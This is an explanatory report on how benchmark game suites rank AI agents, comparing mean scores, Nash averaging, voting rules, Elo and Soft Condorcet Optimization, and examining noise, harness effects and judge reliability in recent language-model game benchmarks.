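Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between tuning settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairings of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The result of a comparison that covers only a few settings may therefore depend more on the choice of settings than on the seeds, and running more seeds won't fix that.

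Tuning also changed the ranking of algorithms. On 49 shared datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with the original code and the recommended or closest available settings, but IQL ranked above BCQ after tuning. On the control tasks, most of the score improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

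Changing the seeds affected the final control ranking less than changing the datasets did. Omi and colleagues picked one good combination of settings for each pairing and trained it with five seeds. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.94 with the ranking from the full search on the interquartile mean, and 0.83 on the optimality gap. Rankings from random groups of datasets had a tau of only about 0.26 with each other, but many of those groups were small, so the comparison with seeds is rough.

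Atari papers differ in more than their choice of games, which can confound comparisons between them. Dehghani and colleagues note that, besides the switch from 49 to 57 games, some papers end a training attempt when the agent loses a life and others when the game is over, and some tune on each game separately. If an agent leads only in comparison with scores copied from another paper, any of these differences may explain its lead.

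Researchers can estimate how much the choice of games affects a ranking by keeping every score fixed and resampling the games. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents build 3D games, drew 100,000 random versions of its task list, each with the original number of tasks in every category. The same few configurations stayed near the top, but their order changed. This method doesn't measure how much scores vary between runs, which would require running the same tasks repeatedly. It also can't show how agents would do on a category that the suite leaves out.

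### Sampling error or specialisation

Whether a changed ranking is a mistake depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. If an organiser wants to know which agent is best on games of this general kind, the games in the suite are a sample, and an agent that leads because the sample happened to suit it has been lucky. A formula of the kind that Hardy and colleagues use for language-model agents shows how much this matters:

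reliability = A / (A + I/k + N/(k × n))

Here k is the number of games and n the number of plays per game. A is the variance in the agents' general strength, and N is the noise of a single play. I is the variance from particular agents suiting particular games.

Suppose A is 1, I is 4 and N is 1. With ten games and ten plays of each, the reliability is 0.71. Raising the number of plays per game to a thousand leaves it at 0.71, because I/k is still 0.4. With forty games and ten plays of each, it rises to 0.91. Extra plays make the result more precise for the games tested, but only adding games makes it a better guide to results on other games.

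Adding games makes a ranking more reliable mainly when the new games differ from the existing ones. Hardy and colleagues calculated that nine varied agent benchmarks would rank models across diverse tasks with a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.44 for one benchmark with the same total number of tasks.

The same calculation would be wrong for someone who needs an agent for a particular kind of game, because the variance I is then part of what the test should measure. Hardy and colleagues similarly treat a good match between a language model and its software as signal for someone buying a complete system, but as error for a researcher ranking the models alone. A developer whose agent will face unreliable controls should care more about OLMCTS's wins with random actions than about OLETS's lead without them.

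An agent can look specialised because the chosen games happen to favour it. If it really is better at some kind of game, it should also do better on new games of that kind. Omi and colleagues ran a similar test on the control datasets. They trained a program to predict each algorithm's score from properties such as the source of the recordings and the length of an attempt, then tested it on unseen families of tasks. The three algorithms it recommended included the top scorer for 63% of the datasets, compared with 47% for the three that were best overall. The average loss from using the best of the three recommendations fell from 0.091 to 0.030.

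Some of the differences between tasks are therefore predictable, so they are not all due to chance. But the predictions still miss most of the detail. The predicted rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the true ones, only slightly better than the 0.32 from using the same overall ranking for every task.

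## Ranking rules meant to withstand duplicated or unrepresentative games

One copied game can change which agent has the highest mean, so an organiser can look for duplicates and remove them or use a ranking rule that copies don't affect.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed one such rule, called Nash averaging. It is based on a hypothetical contest between two players who both know the score table. One picks an agent and wants its score to be high, while the other picks a game and wants that score to be low. They choose at the same time, and each may choose at random with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. The game picker's equilibrium probabilities become the weights of the games, and an agent's rating is its average score under those weights.

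A contest can have several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as possible, and prove that it is unique.

The scores below come from their paper. The fourth game is a near-copy of the third.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Near-copy | Mean of three | Mean of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
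| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding the near-copy reverses the ranking by mean score from A, B, C to C, B, A, but leaves the Nash averages unchanged. In equilibrium, the agent picker chooses A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39, while the game picker chooses game 1 with probability 0.70 and game 3 with probability 0.30. The agent picker's mixture averages 85.06 on each of games 1 and 3 but 85.27 on the near-copy, so the game picker has no reason to choose it.

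If an exact copy of game 3 is added, the game picker can move probability between the two versions without changing any agent's expected score. Their total weight therefore stays at 30%, and the maximum-entropy rule gives each version 15%.

This stability has drawbacks in the example. Game 2 gets no weight, so A would gain nothing by improving on it. A and C also tie in the final ratings, with B only 0.06 points behind.

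Balduzzi and colleagues argue that, apart from the extra computation, organisers lose nothing by including every available game, because easy games can't bias the result. They are right about easy games, which the game picker avoids, but impossible games are more of a problem. If every agent scored 0 on a game like Cavern and more than 0 elsewhere, the game picker would always choose Cavern, and all the agents would tie on 0. An organiser would have to remove such games first.

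### The tie between humans and Atari agents

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The agents included DQN, its successor Rainbow, a human player, an agent that played randomly and one that did nothing. The human tied for first place with the best learned agents. The researchers concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on Atari, and that the suite contained too many games that suited the programs.

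Every agent that the agent picker uses in equilibrium gets the same rating, so the tie shows that the human was strong on some of the games that gave the programs trouble, not that the human was as good as the programs overall. The researchers also used whichever equilibrium their solver found, which may not have had the highest entropy. Using a different equilibrium could change the order further down but not the tie, since agents used in one equilibrium of such a contest share first place in all of them.

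The result is now out of date because Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games in 2020, and an agent that scores higher on every game gets a higher rating however the games are weighted.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on the agent pool, that users cannot control them, and that the equilibrium can change abruptly. In one of their examples with three agents, an arbitrarily small change in the results lowers one agent's rating from 0 to −1.5.

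### Four games out of 54

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) tested Nash averaging on published scores for eight learned agents on 54 Atari games and raised three objections to it.

Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across games. With raw scores, the game picker would always choose Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but the rescaled scores depend on the best and worst agents in the pool.

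Even after rescaling, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games. It also depended on which agents were in the pool. When the researchers added a human player and random play, three of the four games changed.

| Agent pool | Tied for first | Weights of the games |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned agents | Rainbow, Distributional DQN, A3C, Dueling DQN | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 |
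| The same, plus human and random play | Rainbow, Distributional DQN, A3C, human | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

The equilibrium gives weight to exactly as many games as there are agents tied for first, unless some scores happen to coincide. With eight agents, that is at most eight games, however large the suite is.

Rescaling may explain why Montezuma's Revenge went from having no weight to having the largest. If the human scored far more than the programs on it, adding the human would push the programs' rescaled scores towards 0 and make the game picker more likely to choose that game.

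### Letting each game vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each game as a voter that ranks the agents by their average scores on that game. A voting rule then combines the rankings. As with GVGAI's competition points, only the order of the agents matters, so the scores don't need rescaling.

A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats every other agent head to head, where beating an agent means ranking above it on more games than below it. Suppose two games rank three agents A, B, C and three games rank them C, A, B. Agent C ranks above both A and B on three of the five games, so C is the Condorcet winner.

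Some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner. Suppose the five games vote as follows:

| Number of games | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

Now A beats B by 3 games to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The margins are 1, 3 and 1.

Maximal lotteries, the voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues recommend, can handle such cycles. It uses another contest, in which two players each name an agent and the payoff is the margin between the two agents. The equilibrium gives each agent a probability, here 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. A player who faces an opponent using these probabilities can expect:

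- from naming A: 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0
- from naming B: −0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0
- from naming C: 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0

No choice gives an advantage. A gets the largest share because C, the only agent that beats it, loses heavily to B. If one agent beats every other agent head-to-head (a Condorcet winner), it gets 100%. For a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with a share above zero and repeat the calculation on the rest.

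### What the Atari votes showed

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the eight learned agents. Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under every rule. The order of the other agents stayed the same, except for a few swaps under one rule, but A3C ranged from second to fifth. A3C learns by a different kind of method from most of the others, which are variants of DQN.

No two of the 54 games ranked the eight agents in the same order. This surprised the researchers, who suggest counting distinct rankings as a quick measure of a suite's diversity. The measure is weak with this many agents because they can finish in 40,320 different orders, so 54 random rankings would all be different about 96% of the time. A single swap due to noise is also enough to make two otherwise identical rankings differ.

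After the researchers added the human and random play, the human placed anywhere from first to seventh, depending on the rule. The human won under plurality voting, which counts only first places, by scoring highest on 19 games, more than any one program. The programs split the other 35 first places. Rainbow still beat every other agent, including the human, head to head.

Near-copies of an agent can cause this kind of vote-splitting. A clone is an agent that every game ranks right next to an existing one. Under maximal lotteries and two of the other eight rules, adding or removing a clone never changes whether that group of clones or some other agent wins.

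### Copied games still count

The guarantee covers copied agents but not copied games. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to copied games because it would prevent an organiser from making one game count more than another. Under voting, entering a game three times gives it three votes, which may be what the organiser wants.

That is a good argument for letting organisers choose the weights, but it doesn't help an organiser who has included duplicates without noticing. In the example where C is the Condorcet winner, C beats A by 3 games to 2. If the organiser enters one of A's two games three times, A beats C by 4 to 3 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The organiser still has to find the duplicates, for instance with the correlations or joint information gain described earlier.

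Voting can prevent some reversals that affect the mean. In the previous section's example, agent P lost its lead on the mean when a game was copied. Q was ahead on two of the three original games, so Q would win the vote with or without the copy.

The drawback is that a lead of 0.01, which may be noise, counts as much as a decisive one. Lanctot and colleagues say that the discarded scores may contain useful information. They also broke ties at random, so a game on which every agent scored 0 would have added a random ballot.

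### Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization

Elo, the rating system used in chess, also works from head-to-head results. On a game suite, each comparison of two agents on one game counts as a match. Elo gives each agent a rating r and predicts:

probability that agent i beats agent j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

The best-fitting Elo ratings make each agent's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Therefore, if every agent plays every game, Elo ranks the agents by total wins. In the example with a Condorcet winner, A wins seven of its ten matches (five against B and two against C), while C wins six. Elo ranks A first even though C beats A head to head.

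Copied agents can also distort Elo. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents in a cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. All three are rated 0. Adding a copy of C raises B's rating to 63 and lowers A's to −63.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Kemeny ranking, the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. In the same five-game example, the order C, A, B has four disagreements and A, B, C has six. Finding the Kemeny ranking becomes impractical with more than about 20 agents because the number of possible orders grows quickly.

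Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) approximates the Kemeny ranking by giving each agent a rating θ. Whenever a game ranks agent a above agent b, it adds a penalty:

penalty = 1 / (1 + exp((θₐ − θ_b) / τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the game, 0.5 if the ratings are equal, and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. The constant τ sets how quickly the penalty changes. A program adjusts the ratings in small steps to reduce the total penalty. Each disagreement adds at most 1, so the total is roughly the number of disagreements.

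A Condorcet winner provably gets the highest possible rating when the total penalty is at its minimum. The program may stop before it finds that minimum, but in practice it usually gets close. On election and sports data with up to ten alternatives, SCO ordered an average of at most 4.3% of pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking.

SCO also did well at predicting games that were not used to set its ratings. The researchers rated 52,958 players of the seven-player board game Diplomacy and predicted the order of finish in 3,000 such games. SCO misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in a game, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. SCO's lead over Elo is small and slightly overstated, because 8.10 was its lowest error on the test games before further training made it worse.

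### Rankings from sampled plays

The rules so far assume that the organiser already has a full score table. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot and colleagues, January 2026) compares how quickly different rules reach a good ranking when scores arrive a few at a time. It uses published results for eight agents, including a human player and random play, on 57 Atari games. At each step, a rule receives one simulated score for each of two agents on one game, then updates its ranking. Each score is drawn from a bell curve with the agent's published average and standard deviation for that game.

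The researchers averaged each method's error over 10,000 steps, so a method that finds a good ranking early has a lower average error. When ranking all eight agents, the error is the share of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. When ranking the top three, 5/7 of the error depends on how many of the right agents the method misses and 2/7 on the order of those it includes.

They also tested the methods on 50 invented games whose rankings were noisy versions of a known true ranking. The last two columns give the top-three error when these rankings varied a little and when they varied more.

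| Rule | Atari, top three | Atari, all eight | Invented, little variation | Invented, more variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Elo | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| Nash averaging | 0.241 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Plain averaging | 0.242 | 0.260 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

(The Atari figures for Nash averaging come from a version that updates after every step, and the other figures from versions that use all the data so far.)

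Over all eight Atari agents, SCO put an average of 0.2 pairs in the wrong order and Elo 0.3, so the two performed almost equally well. Nash averaging got three pairs wrong and plain averaging seven. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Nash averaging did badly because its way of choosing games favours those on which the agents score poorly, and the rankings on those games may differ greatly from the consensus.

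Plain averaging was the best ranking rule on the invented games but the worst on Atari. Scores in every invented game were spread evenly over the same range. The researchers rescaled the Atari scores to a common range too, but when one agent scores far above the others, the others' scores can still end up close together near the bottom of the range. This may be why averaging did so much worse on Atari.

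Another experiment added eight near-copies of agents to the invented games with little variation. Elo's top-three error rose from 0.009 to 0.017. The error of maximal lotteries rose more, from 0.019 to 0.055, even though that rule, unlike Elo, has a guarantee against copied agents. The guarantee applies to complete ballots, and here each method had to rank twice as many agents from the same number of plays.

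### The reference ranking and the games that disagree with it

Nobody knows the true ranking of the eight Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues used the Kemeny ranking of the same 57 games as their reference. This favours SCO, which is designed to approximate the Kemeny ranking. Plain averaging and Nash averaging are designed for other purposes, and much of their error would remain even with unlimited plays. The Atari test therefore measures how quickly each rule approaches the majority ranking across these 57 games, but not whether that ranking is correct. On the invented games, where the true ranking was known, SCO did slightly worse than Elo.

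The majority view also hides a lot of disagreement between games. Fifteen of the 57 games put at least eight of the 28 pairs in a different order from the reference (a Kendall's tau of 0.43 or less). A random order would differ on 14 pairs on average. These fifteen games may test skills that the others don't, but the Kemeny ranking treats them as noisy measurements of one true order.

A majority rule limits the influence of a few badly designed games, but it also limits the influence of a few games that test a rare skill. Nash averaging can instead give a few games much of the weight, as when it gave Montezuma's Revenge 40%. An organiser who cares about exploration might prefer that, but would be relying on the equilibrium weights to favour the right games.

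SCO rankings still depend on the choice of games. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used SCO to rank 16 search algorithms separately on four sets of games, with each game as one ballot. An algorithm they developed with a language model came first on all four sets. RPO, an older algorithm, came second on the 50 training games and on 19 held-out games, but 14th on 360 computer-generated games.

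The SCO ratings all lay between about 490 and 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which makes the gaps hard to interpret. Li and colleagues therefore also report how often one algorithm outranked another. Their algorithm outranked PUCT, a standard search method, on 65% of the training games and 70% of the computer-generated ones. On the fourth set, 17 games in which trained neural networks guided the search, the figure was 53%, and the margin of error included 50%. If the researchers had pooled all 446 ballots, the computer-generated games would have had 81% of the votes, and RPO's two second places would have had little effect on the ranking.

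## How well game suites separate language-model agents

Three recent suites test language models on games. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the GVGAI games for language models to play from text in *GVGAI-LLM*. At every move, the model gets the rules in plain English, a map drawn in text characters and a list of actions. It has no simulator to plan with and, in the standard set-up, no record of its earlier moves. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) built PlaySuite from free games by independent developers in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*. Models play these games from screen images with a keyboard and mouse. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote text games with hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Each agent plays a game five or ten times in a row, which gives it a chance to learn the rules.

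| Suite | Games | Models | Plays per model and game | Score | Worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVGAI-LLM (2026 revision) | 6 | 9 | 25 | Win rate | 0% to 54% |
| PlaySuite (October 2026) | 5,734 | 14 | Apparently 1 | Progress from 0 to 4, rated by a model | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Learn2Play Bench (October 2026) | 20 | 11 | 3 series of 5 or 10 | Best score in a series, as % of a reference score | 34.0 to 80.1 |

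The GVGAI-LLM figures are unweighted averages over the six games, while Learn2Play Bench counts its five hardest games three times each. The PlaySuite figures cover the 5,630 games from the website itch.io.

### Floors, spread and overlapping intervals

None of the nine models won any of its 25 plays of Boulderdash, a GVGAI-LLM game, so the results don't separate them, though a model's true win rate could still be as high as 13%. RealSokoban, a set of human-designed box-pushing puzzles, separates the models only slightly better. Six never won it, two won once each, and DeepSeek-R3.2 won 24% of its plays. No game was so easy that every model won all its plays. Escape has the widest range, from 0% to 96%, but Zelda has the largest between-agent variance because its scores split more evenly into high and low.

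The choice of games may have contributed to the floor effects. Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on the full collection and used its win rates to choose six games of different difficulty. In their published list of 116 games, however, the model won at least one play in 22, and none of those 22 was chosen.

Models that rank next to each other are hard to tell apart. Ranking the nine models on each of the six games gives 48 adjacent pairs, and the published 95% intervals overlap in all but three. One of the three is the top pair on Escape, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 96% (interval 80% to 99%) and DeepSeek-R3.2 scores 60% (41% to 77%). Pooling the games helps. Gemini 3 Flash averages 54.0% over the six and o3-mini 41.3%, a gap of about three standard errors, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R3.2 (38.7%) are still too close to separate.

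Learn2Play Bench scores and their variation between series fall into three groups. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations, assuming that the average of three series follows a normal distribution.

| Model | Score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 77.0–83.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 70.0–82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 71.6–77.4 |
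| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 67.6–77.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 67.6–76.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 64.2–72.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 55.5–61.1 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 52.9–61.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 51.7–60.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 50.0–58.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 30.4–37.6 |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, except between Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash and between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The suite can distinguish a strong model from a middling one, but it can't reliably order the top six.

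None of the first twelve games in the Learn2Play results has all eleven models scoring at the floor or all eleven at the ceiling. Lost and Found has the widest range of scores (9 to 100), followed by Castaway (18 to 100) and PrimordialSoup (23 to 100). DreamGarden (68 to 84) and Dungeon (70 to 99) have the narrowest ranges. GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score in every series of the three games with the widest ranges, but it came ninth on DreamGarden.

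PlaySuite reports averages for the whole suite and for each genre, but no scores for single games and no standard deviations, so floors, variance ratios, information gain and correlations between games can't be calculated. Confidence intervals can be calculated only for the share of games on which a model made at least partial progress. On the 5,630 itch.io games, this share was 19.5% for the best model, Qwen3-Omni, and 17.7% for the next, Qwen2.5-VL. Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the intervals just overlap. The intervals also overlap for all other pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, except the last pair.

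Model rankings within each PlaySuite genre were similar to the overall ranking, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. Some of this agreement is automatic because the overall ranking includes each genre's games, and adventure games alone make up 39% of the itch.io set. Still, mixing genres seems to add little diversity in how the games separate these fourteen models.

### Information gain with only three series

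Learn2Play Bench publishes an average and a standard deviation for each model and game, which is enough to apply the Gaussian formula of Stephenson and colleagues. Here, one result is a model's best score in one series.

On DreamGarden, Claude Opus 5 averages 84.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and Kimi K3 averages 82.6 with 1.3. For a result of 84.3, the weights are:

- Kimi K3: exp(−1.7² / (2 × 2.1²)) / 2.1 = 0.343
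- Claude Opus 5 itself: 1 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.625

The weights of all eleven models add up to 1.68, so the probability is 0.37 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.20 for Kimi K3. The entropy of this row is 2.50 bits. Repeating the calculation for the other ten models gives an average row entropy of 2.87 bits. The information gain is therefore log₂ 11 − 2.87 = 3.46 − 2.87 = 0.59 bits.

Ecosphere, a game about stocking a habitat, has average scores from 34.5 to 79.9, a range nearly three times DreamGarden's. But its standard deviations run from 5 to 27 points. Its average row entropy is 3.36 bits, so the gain is only 0.10.

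DreamGarden's advantage depends heavily on a few very small standard deviations, including 0.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These estimates are unreliable because each comes from only three series, and a standard deviation estimated from three results falls below a third of its true value about one time in ten. Using each game's average noise for every model instead lowers the gain to 0.07 bits for DreamGarden and 0.03 for Ecosphere, so DreamGarden still leads, but by much less. Several other games have the same zero-noise problem as the GVGAI win rates, because some models got the same best score in all three series.

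### Language models and planners on the same games

GVGAI-LLM's win rates allow an exact calculation of the mutual information between model and outcome. On Zelda, the nine models' average win rate is 28.4%, which has an entropy of 0.86 bits. The entropies of the individual models' win rates average 0.44 bits, so the mutual information is 0.42 bits.

Li and colleagues also ran three older planners, OLETS and two of GVGAI's sample agents, on the same six games, with 25 plays each. They compare the planners' scores with those of the language-model agents but don't examine whether the games that separate the language-model agents also separate the planners. The table shows this comparison, calculated from their win rates. The "top three" are Gemini 3 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R3.2.

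| Game | Nine language models | Bits | Bits, top three only | Three planners | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 0–76% | 0.42 | 0.01 | 24–76% | 0.15 |
| Aliens | 0–80% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 100% | 0 |
| Escape | 0–96% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0–68% | 0.32 |
| Sokoban | 0–68% | 0.36 | 0.01 | 24–40% | 0.02 |
| RealSokoban | 0–24% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0% | 0 |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4–56% | 0.18 |

Three equally good agents would show about 0.02 bits by chance, so values near that are not evidence of a difference between agents. Escape and Zelda distinguish among the language models and among the planners. Aliens separates only the language models, because the planners always win it, and Boulderdash separates only the planners. Six games and three planners are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a game that separates planners does not necessarily separate language models.

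OLETS and Gemini 3 Flash both have an average win rate of 54.0%, but their wins come from different games. Removing Boulderdash puts Gemini 3 Flash ahead by 64.8% to 53.6%, while removing Escape puts OLETS ahead by 51.2% to 45.6%.

The ten-game set that identified 27 planners almost perfectly has had only a weak test with a language model. GPT-4o-mini lost every play on eight of the ten games. It won half its plays of Sister Saviour, a deceptive game that very few planners could win. The Sister Saviour result comes from at most ten plays, and a stronger model might do differently on the eight games GPT-4o-mini lost.

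The language models also play without the planners' simulator, but they don't have the planners' 40-millisecond limit. A move took o3-mini about 36 seconds and DeepSeek's reasoning model 166 seconds.

### The harness changes the ranking

A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In Learn2Play Bench, GPT-5.6-SOL scored 57.0 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 74.3 in Codex, the harness made by its developer, OpenAI. This 17-point gain is larger than the 12-point gap between first and sixth place in the table of models. Claude Opus 5 rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, higher than any model scored in OpenCode. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers train models on their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models.

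The harness also affects how far apart two models are:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 74.5 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
| Full record of earlier plays | 60.9 | 48.7 | 12.2 |
| Reflexion (the model writes itself lessons after each play) | 64.8 | 53.5 | 11.3 |
| No memory between plays | 53.4 | 48.7 | 4.7 |

The games are the same in every row. OpenCode lets a model write programs, review its logs and plan several moves at once, which helps the strong model and seems to hurt the weak one. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored higher in OpenCode than with the simpler methods, but GPT-5 Mini scored lower in OpenCode than with any of the six methods Li and colleagues tried. Their conclusion that OpenCode outperforms the simpler methods when the model is the same therefore doesn't hold for every model. How well a game separates language models also depends on the harness.

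Even a small change to the prompt can reorder models. PlaySuite tested every model with and without a text record of its last three interactions. On the itch.io games, Qwen3-Omni scored highest without the record, but adding it put Gemma-4-26B first, at 1.02 on the 0-to-4 scale. Adding the record changed the order of 28 of the 89 pairs of models whose scores differed without it, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.37.

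GVGAI-LLM includes a similar experiment with six models. When Llama 3.2 90B also received a history of the game, it went from no wins in 25 plays of Aliens to 13. Pooled over the game's five levels, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. Li and colleagues advise treating such differences as noise because none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but they tested each level separately, with five plays per set-up. The history lowered o3-mini's win rate on Sokoban from 52% to 16%.

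### Progress scores from a model acting as judge

Thousands of games have no common score, so PlaySuite uses a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, to watch a video of each play. The judge reports whether it saw particular events, and a fixed rule converts its answers into a level:

- 1: the player clearly controls the game
- 2: the score rises or the player reaches a new area
- 3: both of those happen, or the player completes an objective
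- 4: the game shows a victory screen

The scale is coarse, so a model that collects one coin and a model that collects fifty can both get a 2. Each play of an itch.io game also lasts only five minutes of game time, with about 100 actions, which may be too short to realistically get a 4 in a long game. Both limits create ties between models that the games' own scores might break.

Varghese and colleagues checked the judge against six people on 60 videos. The judge and a person assigned levels no more than one apart in 90.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.0% for two people. Agreement within one level is weak evidence for small differences between models, because the best and worst models on itch.io are only 0.41 levels apart without history. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of games, but an error that favours one style of play would not, and 60 videos spread over fourteen models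 are too few to find one. The choice of judge matters too, since Gemma-4-31B came within one level of a person in only 77.3% of comparisons.

### Many games or many plays

These tables contain so few repeated plays because plays are expensive. In Learn2Play Bench, one play with Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode cost an estimated $2.57. Running that model on 20 games would cost about $70,000 at 1,369 plays per game, the number for each agent in the GVGAI planner table. Separating Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra at their current gap would take about 20 series per game instead of three, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.

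PlaySuite uses many games and has each model play each game once, rather than repeating games. This is a sensible way to rank models overall, but one play isn't enough to tell whether a model did badly because the game doesn't suit it or because it was unlucky. The ranking also doesn't reliably separate models with similar scores. Rankings from random samples of 200 itch.io games had a median correlation of 0.937 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same in only 55.5% of samples. With 2,000 games it was the same in 87.5%, though that figure is inflated because the samples overlap with the full set.

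### Games that stop separating as models improve

A game can go from too hard to nearly solved within two generations of models. In GVGAI-LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash won 12% of its plays of Escape and Gemini 3 Flash won 96%. Between the same two models, the win rate rose from 4% to 80% on Aliens and from 0% to 76% on Zelda.

Zelda provides the most information about the full pool of models but, as the column for the top three shows, almost none about the strongest, which all win between 64% and 76% of their Zelda plays. RealSokoban ranks fifth of the six games for the full pool but third for the top three. If later models start to win Boulderdash, it could become the most useful of the six games.

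Lost and Found has the widest score spread of the twelve Learn2Play games, but it may be the next to stop separating models well. Most of the spread comes from three of the eleven models, which score below 30. The other eight already score between 82 and 100, so if an organiser dropped the weakest three, the remaining scores would all be close to the ceiling.

Newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 58.3 on Learn2Play Bench in October 2026, compared with 72.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Haunted Inn, the scores were 25.0 and 71.7. An organiser therefore can't tell from a model's version number which games it will score well on, and has to test each new model before deciding which games to retire.
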